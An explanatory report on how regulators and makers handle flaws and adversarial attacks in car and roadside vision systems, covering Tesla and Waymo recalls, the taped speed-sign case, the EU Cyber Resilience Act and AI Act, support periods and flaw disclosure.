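Tesla delivered the fix for its December 2023 recall of about 2 million cars over the air, but the investigation that led to the recall took more than two years. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and widened it in June 2022. Tesla agreed to the recall while stating that it did not accept the agency's analysis.

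The recall came 28 months after the investigation began. Tesla then started sending out the update within days, and most of the cars had it within four months. Faster radio links would hardly have shortened the whole process, because most of the time was spent establishing that drivers' inattention was a defect in the car and agreeing on what to do about it.

NHTSA could not test Tesla's remedy on the road before the cars received it. In April 2024 it opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can press Tesla for another. The cars count as remedied while the query is open. The query was still open in late 2025, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

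An authority that had to approve the remedy beforehand might have caught some of its weaknesses. For example, it could have asked why drivers were able to turn part of the remedy off. But it could not have known how drivers would behave after months of use, and waiting for its decision would have delayed whatever benefit the remedy had.

### Waymo's towed truck

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it pointed in one direction while moving in another, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path.

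Waymo started installing corrected software on 20 December 2023 and had finished on all 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024. The recall it filed in February was therefore mainly a public record of a defect it had already fixed.

The cars in the two collisions ran the same software, so they shared a weakness and made the same mistake when they met the same unusual scene. An altered road sign would put every car with the same network in that position. Waymo could respond within weeks because it operates its own fleet, which most carmakers do not.

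### How many cars a recall reaches

Recalls that require a workshop visit reach a much smaller share of cars than downloads do. In the United States, they commonly reach about two-thirds to three-quarters of the cars within 18 months, and a smaller share of older cars, whose makers often lack the current owner's address. Tesla's downloaded Autosteer update had reached 98.8% of the affected cars by the end of 2025.

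In a recall of 2 million cars, a completion rate of 98.8% leaves 24,000 cars without the fix, while a rate of 70% leaves 600,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of over-the-air updates, because Tesla's cars were newer than average and nearly all had a data connection.

### Would tape on a sign count?

In 2019, McAfee reported to a carmaker that a strip of tape on a speed limit sign made its car read 35 as 85. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker that receives such a report must decide whether it describes a cyber threat that needs a response.

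The regulation lists threats that every maker has to consider, including hacked servers, forged radio messages and malicious updates, but not altered road signs. The two closest entries concern interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and the manipulation of information that a sensor collects. The example for the second is a magnet held against a sensor on the gearbox. Tape on a sign also manipulates what a sensor collects, but without touching the car.

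The countermeasures on the list fit the problem badly. The regulation addresses interference with sensors by prescribing security controls on systems with remote access, and tampering with hardware by prescribing measures against unauthorised access, but neither stops a camera from seeing tape. Cars must also verify that messages they receive are authentic, which works for a digitally signed radio message but not for a painted metal sign. The list's suggestion to compare data from different sources, as a car does when it checks a sign against a map, would help, although it appears under falsified driving data.

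The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A maker could therefore argue that the attack is outside the regulation, because tape on a sign does not damage a component or break into one. The maker could add, as Mobileye did, that the altered sign might also fool a human driver.

The argument for including it is stronger, because the regulation covers threats to the vehicle's functions, not just its parts, and requires makers to assess "any other relevant risk" beyond those on the list. If the listed countermeasures are not sufficient, the maker must find another. Makers must also keep checking whether their protections still work as new weaknesses emerge. A published attack that makes a car accelerate is hard to exclude from these requirements.

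The maker does not have to retrain the network even if the attack is relevant. The maker ranks the risk itself, and could rank it low because the driver is supposed to watch the speed and nobody has used the attack maliciously. It might then limit the speeds that cruise control accepts, or do nothing and record its reasons. The authority would see the decision only if the maker included it in the yearly report or an auditor asked for it.

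In the United States, NHTSA would judge a fault by the danger it poses, whatever the maker calls the cause. It has already treated poor handling of speed limits as a safety defect in a case where no attacker was involved. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, partly because they could respond inadequately to changes in the posted limit.

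Cars have also been recalled over an attack that only researchers had carried out. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. That attack was much more dangerous than tape because it gave the researchers access to the brakes and steering from any distance, and in principle to many cars at once.

In 2016 guidance, NHTSA said that when no incident had occurred, it would judge the likelihood of an attack by how long the weakness had been known, the expertise and equipment an attacker needs, how easily the attacker can learn about the system, and the opportunity to attack. Most of these factors make an attack with McAfee's tape more likely. The method has been public since 2020, a roll of tape costs a few dollars, and road signs are unguarded.

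The low severity of the problem counts against a recall. The tape affected only one type of sign and often failed, the driver had to engage the function, and braking overrode it. NHTSA would have little reason to act if the car only displayed the wrong number. The case for a recall would be much stronger, even before the first crash, if a widely sold car drove itself at the false speed without asking the driver.

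Neither NHTSA nor any approval authority appears to have required a fix for an altered-sign attack. A crash would put more pressure on them to do so, if someone could show that an attack caused it. Regulation 155 requires cars to provide data for analysing attempted attacks, but it does not explicitly require camera images. Without those images, investigators could not tell an attack from an ordinary misreading.

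## How long must makers supply fixes, and what else has been proposed?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require the maker of a connected roadside camera to fix its security flaws for as long as the camera is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. The full rules apply from 11 December 2027. They exclude type-approved cars, and EU law sets no comparable number of years for those. The rules also don't require a camera maker to retrain its neural network to read new licence plates.

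### The support period

The act covers hardware and software that connects to another device or network, even indirectly. A plate reader with a mobile connection clearly qualifies. A detection camera wired only to the signal controller in a roadside cabinet probably does too, because the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) define an indirect connection as one that runs through a larger system. The act also covers the maker's servers if the product cannot work without them, so a maker whose software reads plates in the cloud must keep that software secure.

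The maker must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. The maker sets the length of this period, but it must reflect how long the product will probably be in use, given the kind of product and what users can reasonably expect. The minimum is five years unless the product has a shorter life. The act's preamble lists routers, microprocessors and industrial control systems as examples of products that often need longer support.

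The European Commission's 2022 proposal capped required support at five years, or at the product's expected lifetime if that was shorter. A parliamentary committee then called for a flexible duration, and negotiators agreed on the five-year minimum in November 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. Parliament adopted the text in March 2024 by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions.

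A maker may still find reasons for a short support period. It can take into account what competitors offer and how long its suppliers support the main components, so a camera maker might point to a chip supplier that ends support after eight years. The maker has to record its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it. If makers of a type of product systematically choose periods that are too short, the Commission can set a longer minimum for that type.

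During the support period, the maker must test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates free of charge. It can charge for updates only if the product is tailor-made and the business customer agrees. The maker must also tell buyers the month and year support ends.

### A roadside camera with a twelve-year life

If a maker supplies a plate reader to a city in March 2028 and both expect it to last twelve years, support should continue until about March 2040. The period starts when the maker first supplies that plate reader on the EU market, so if it sat in a distributor's warehouse for a year, the city would get one year less of support.

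Each security update must stay available for ten years after its release or until support ends, whichever is later.

| Update released | Ten years later | Must stay available until |
|---|---|---|
| March 2029 | March 2039 | March 2040, when support ends |
| March 2034 | March 2044 | March 2044 |
| March 2039 | March 2049 | March 2049 |

A technician who resets the camera in 2045 could therefore still download the last updates, but the maker would not have to fix a flaw discovered in 2041.

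The act lets the maker of a software product limit fixes to its newest version if users of older versions get that version free and do not have to pay to adapt their hardware or other software. If the plate-reading software counts as such a product, and in 2033 its maker releases a version whose larger network needs a faster chip, the maker would have to pay for the new chip or keep fixing the old version until 2040. Owners of Tesla's Hardware 3 could not use this rule, because the act excludes their cars and their complaint is about missing functions, not security flaws.

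The act exempts spare parts that replace identical components and are made to the same specifications. If the camera's computer fails in 2036, the city can install another of the same design, but the replacement will have the same limits on what software it can run.

Before going out of business, a maker must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. No other company has to take over its duties. The preamble suggests that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue the work. For a vision system, that company would also need the network's weights, the training images, the software that converts the network for the chip, and a way to sign updates so that the camera accepts them.

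Public authorities must consider a maker's ability to handle vulnerabilities when they buy, and any customer can set terms stricter than the legal minimum. The city could write the twelve years into its contract. It could also add yearly accuracy checks and retraining for new plate designs, which the act does not require.

### Reporting, and cameras already installed

Cameras sold before 11 December 2027 don't have to meet the full rules unless someone substantially modifies them later, but the duty to report attacks has applied to them since 11 September 2026.

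A maker that learns an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe security incidents, such as an attacker putting malicious code into the maker's update system, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The maker must also inform affected users.

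Makers don't have to report flaws that researchers find in good faith. If the rules had applied to Flock Safety in the United States, the company would not have had to report the researcher's warning of March 2025, but it might have had to report the later theft of images from a roadside camera. Likewise, a maker might not have to report a published attack on a plate reader until someone used it maliciously.

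### Is a misread plate a security vulnerability?

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Kalidasu and Ganapathy seem to have exploited such a weakness in a plate reader's network by putting a printed border around a number plate. But most of the act's specific requirements concern ordinary software security, such as access control, encryption and protection of stored data. A maker could argue that its camera had recorded the border accurately and that nobody had broken into the system.

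No court has settled the question, but the broader reading is more convincing. The act requires security appropriate to the risks, and the maker's risk assessment has to consider the product's purpose and operating environment. A plate reader's purpose is to read plates correctly, and drivers have an obvious motive to prevent that.

If the border does count as a vulnerability, the fix may require new weights. The act calls for makers to separate security updates from functional ones where technically feasible, which is hard with a neural network because weights that resist the border may also cause new errors on ordinary plates. The act favours automatic installation of security updates, so a city could receive these errors overnight. The city can postpone or switch off automatic updates, but then the camera stays vulnerable while staff test the new network.

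### The AI Act at the roadside

The *EU AI Act* (2024) places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, clarified that a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would be dangerous.

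| Camera | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the red light for cars while a pedestrian is still crossing | Yes | It protects the pedestrian, and an error could cause a collision |
| Counts waiting cars to shorten queues | No, if separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights | It improves efficiency |
| Identifies cars in speeding cases | Not under the road-traffic entry | It records offences and doesn't control traffic |
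| Reads plates to find wanted cars | Not under the road-traffic entry | It supports police work, which has separate entries |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It also requires makers, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, attacks discussed in earlier sections that UN Regulation 155 doesn't name. But Article 15 doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or specify how many a maker has to try. Technical standards are supposed to provide such details, and their late arrival was one reason for the 2026 amendment.

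A high-risk camera that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 demands. Patched software and encrypted storage should therefore not be enough if the camera's neural network is easy to fool. The accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

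The AI Act allows some retraining without a new assessment. A substantial modification requires one, but a change counts as substantial only if the maker did not plan it in the initial assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the act also exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and documented. A camera whose weights stay fixed between yearly updates may not "continue to learn" in this sense, but the general definition should still allow planned retraining. Makers of road-traffic systems normally carry out the assessment themselves, so they don't need an authority to approve the plan.

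The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk road-traffic systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A high-risk detection camera that a city installs in 2026 and expects to keep for twelve years would have to comply by August 2030, with about eight years of service left.

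The exemption applies to a whole model, so a maker that sells the first camera of a model before December 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new duties. A significant redesign would end the exemption, which gives the maker a reason not to change the design. It is unclear whether new weights alone count as a significant change. The incentive to keep the design unchanged largely disappears in 2030 for cameras used by public authorities.

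### Why the AI Act reaches cars only indirectly

Carmakers have no direct duty under the AI Act to resist adversarial examples, because Article 15 doesn't apply to them. The act lists vehicle-approval laws in Section B of its first annex, and under the amended Article 2, most of the act doesn't apply to AI in Section B products. The exceptions are the rule that classifies such systems as high-risk, a new rule on road testing and some of the final provisions. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by a European transport partnership, is therefore misleading when it gives vehicle safety components as an example of products with high-risk duties from 2 August 2028.

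Instead, the final provisions amend the vehicle laws. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, a law firm's copy of these provisions, shows the standard wording as it applies to airport security equipment. When the Commission adopts detailed rules involving AI, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The wording for the vehicle laws is similar. The provisions have applied since 27 July 2026.

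This wording sets no deadline for a rule on altered signs. The amendment moved machinery to Section B as well. It ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, but gave no such order for cars.

The new rule on road testing lets EU countries allow tests of AI in Section B products on real roads, to check whether the systems meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15. The maker and the authority must agree on a test plan. A country could use such tests to find out how production cars respond to altered signs, although the rule does not require this.

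Since 2022, EU consumer law has also required sellers to supply the updates that keep goods with digital functions, including cars, in conformity with the contract for as long as a consumer can reasonably expect. But sellers usually can't retrain a network, and the law doesn't specify how many years are reasonable for a car.

### Approving a future change in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. A maker that follows its approved plan doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers.

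The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol and an assessment of their effects. The protocol explains how the maker will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release the network. For example, a company might plan to retrain its X-ray software for a second brand of scanner. It could release the new version under the plan only if the software still found a fixed share of the tumours in a reserved test set.

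A similar plan for traffic sign recognition might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New weights for the same camera and chip, and up to 20 more types of sign |
| Excluded changes | New functions, such as letting cruise control adopt the limit |
| Ordinary tests | No loss of accuracy for any type of sign, and fewer than one in 1,000 signs newly misread |
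| Attack tests | All published stickers, and a new search for attacks on the new weights |
| Release | First to 1,000 cars for four weeks, with a tested way back to the old network |

Under the rule from the section on testing, verifying the limit on newly misread signs would require the new network to read about 3,000 independent signs without error, all of which the old network had read correctly.

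Such a plan would suit countries with type approval. Under UN Regulation 156 on software updates, the maker decides whether its old test results still cover a retrained network. A plan would replace that judgement with limits the authority had already accepted, and a fix could reach cars sooner. In the United States, where carmakers need no approval for an update, a compulsory plan would add a step.

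The medical model has weaknesses when applied to road systems. A doctor often checks what medical software reports, whereas a driver may have only seconds to notice an error. The reserved test set also becomes less informative with each update, so someone has to keep adding new images. Nobody can predict the next sticker attack, but a plan can specify how thoroughly the maker must search for one.

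An approved plan also only permits updates. A maker that has lost interest in its older cars could hold one and never use it.

### A support period for cars

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Making Security Sustainable* (2018) that durable products with software, including cars, need security patches for decades. He also argued that scrapping them early for lack of patches would harm the environment.

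The table shows how much of a car's life a fixed support period would not cover. The first estimate assumes that every car lasts exactly 20 years, and the second uses the 5% annual scrappage rate from the exposure calculation in an earlier section.

| Support after sale | Time on the road without support, 20-year life | The same, 5% scrapped each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 77% |
| 10 years | 50% | 60% |
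| 15 years | 25% | 46% |
| 20 years | 0% | 36% |

The second estimate is too high for long periods because it assumes a constant scrappage rate. Even so, applying the Cyber Resilience Act's five-year minimum to cars would leave them without guaranteed fixes for most of their lives. Ten years would not be enough either, since most EU cars are already older than that.

Carmakers can object that long support is expensive. Suppose each retrained network costs €2 million to convert and test for an old chip, as in the earlier example, and the maker releases one every two years from the sixth year to the twentieth. The eight releases would cost €16 million, which is €16 per car if the maker sold a million cars with the chip and €800 per car if it sold 20,000. A maker that sets the money aside when it sells the cars doesn't have to recover it later from the few still on the road. Small makers would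 need a shared camera supplier or a lower-cost alternative.

Makers can also object that they can't promise a fix for an unknown attack when the chip is already working at its limit. But they could sometimes meet a support duty with simpler measures than retraining, such as disconnecting the sign reading from the cruise control, if the law stated when a maker may remove a function that the buyer paid for.

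Bankruptcy is harder to deal with. The electric-car maker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, leaving thousands of owners unsure who would maintain their cars' software. A law could require makers to deposit code, weights and replacement signing keys with an independent party. Another company could then continue the work, though someone would still have to pay it. The deposit would also need strong protection, because a thief with the keys could sign malicious updates.

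### Published end dates

Stating when support will end costs a maker almost nothing compared with providing the support. In 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, checked the product pages of 184 connected products and found no information on how long the software would be supported for nearly 89% of them. In 2025, Consumer Reports and other American groups proposed a model law that would require makers of connected consumer products to disclose how long they will provide software support.

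A single support date would give a car buyer too little information, because a maker might patch the radio software for 15 years, supply maps for ten and stop retraining the vision network after six. A buyer who saw only "supported until 2041" could easily assume that the maker would keep updating the camera system to recognize new signs until then. Separate dates for security fixes, maps and the vision network would prevent this misunderstanding.

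Publishing the date when a car's software support ends would warn used-car buyers, who might otherwise learn of it only after the purchase. An early date could reduce the car's value and lead some owners to scrap it sooner, but hiding the date would not extend support. Published dates might also push makers to compete on longer support, though without a required minimum they could all choose a short period.

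### Computers that a workshop can replace

Updates supplied during a support period can't increase an old chip's memory bandwidth, but replacing the computer could, if the carmaker designed the car to allow it. When Volvo introduced a faster central computer in 2025, it offered owners of early EX90 cars a free replacement. Those cars were only about a year old and similar to the new ones, so this was much easier than upgrading a fifteen-year-old car.

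To allow later upgrades, engineers would have to build in more cooling, electrical and data capacity than the first computer needs. They would be guessing what a chip will require ten years later, and every buyer would pay for the spare capacity. The upgraded car might also need better cameras and another approval. If each upgrade cost $1,000, the price Tesla once charged subscribers for Hardware 3, upgrading all 4 million Hardware 3 cars would cost $4 billion.

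Replacing a car's computer also produces electronic waste. If a computer weighs 1 kilogram and a car 1.8 tonnes, 1,800 discarded computers weigh as much as one scrapped car, so upgrades would avoid as much waste by weight as they create if one in 1,800 saved a car from being scrapped early. Weight understates the harm from discarded computers, because making chips takes a lot of energy and chemicals for their size. Few owners are likely to scrap a working car because it misreads signs, so upgrades might also save fewer cars than their supporters expect.

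A more modest law could require the computer to be a separate part that a workshop can exchange without replacing the windscreen camera or the wiring. This would make it easier for the maker to offer a faster version, without obliging it to develop one.

### Attack tests in approvals and ratings

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends systematic security checks of AI models and their data throughout a vehicle's life. Approval authorities could require an attack test, or Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, could add one to its existing assessment of speed assistance.

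Track tests would cost little compared with developing a new car, even if repeating them at night, in rain and at higher speeds multiplied the time. Wang and colleagues expected 30 passes by an altered sign to take ten hours or more. If the sign never fooled the car in those passes, testers could rule out a success rate above about 10% for that sign in that light.

Choosing the attacks is harder. If the testers publish a fixed set of stickers, makers can train their networks to resist those stickers, but the networks may remain vulnerable to others. Keeping the stickers secret and changing them every year would help, though it would make cars tested in different years harder to compare. A thorough test would also use the network's weights to search for attacks, but makers regard the weights as trade secrets. An accredited laboratory could run this search at the maker's premises and publish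 only the result.

A rating also becomes outdated when the maker retrains the network. The laboratory could repeat its computer search for each new set of weights, and repeat the track tests only if the result got worse. Opponents can fairly object that nobody has documented a malicious attack of this kind, while ordinary failures to detect pedestrians injure people. That is a good reason to keep attack tests small and to start with functions that act on a sign without the driver's confirmation.

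### Disclosing weaknesses in a model

Security researchers normally report a software flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before publishing. This works less well when a maker disputes that the weakness is a flaw, as Mobileye did with the taped speed-limit sign.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a separate procedure for disclosing weaknesses in AI models. Developers would describe in more detail what a model should and should not do, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. The proposal covers AI in general, but the developer of a sign-recognition network, for example, might state that it should read any sign that most drivers can read. The panel could then show the taped sign to a group of drivers to check whether most of them can read it.

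A disclosure law for cars could require the maker to tell owners which models and software versions a confirmed attack affects, what the car does with the false reading, and whether a fix is planned. One objection is that this would help attackers, particularly if the cars can't be repaired. The Cyber Resilience Act allows makers to withhold details of a fixed vulnerability until users have had a chance to install the update, if publication would do more harm than good. For cars that will never receive a fix, waiting for one would mean never telling their owners about the attack. The maker could instead withhold the design of the sticker used in the attack and warn owners not to let cruise control set its speed from limits read by the camera.
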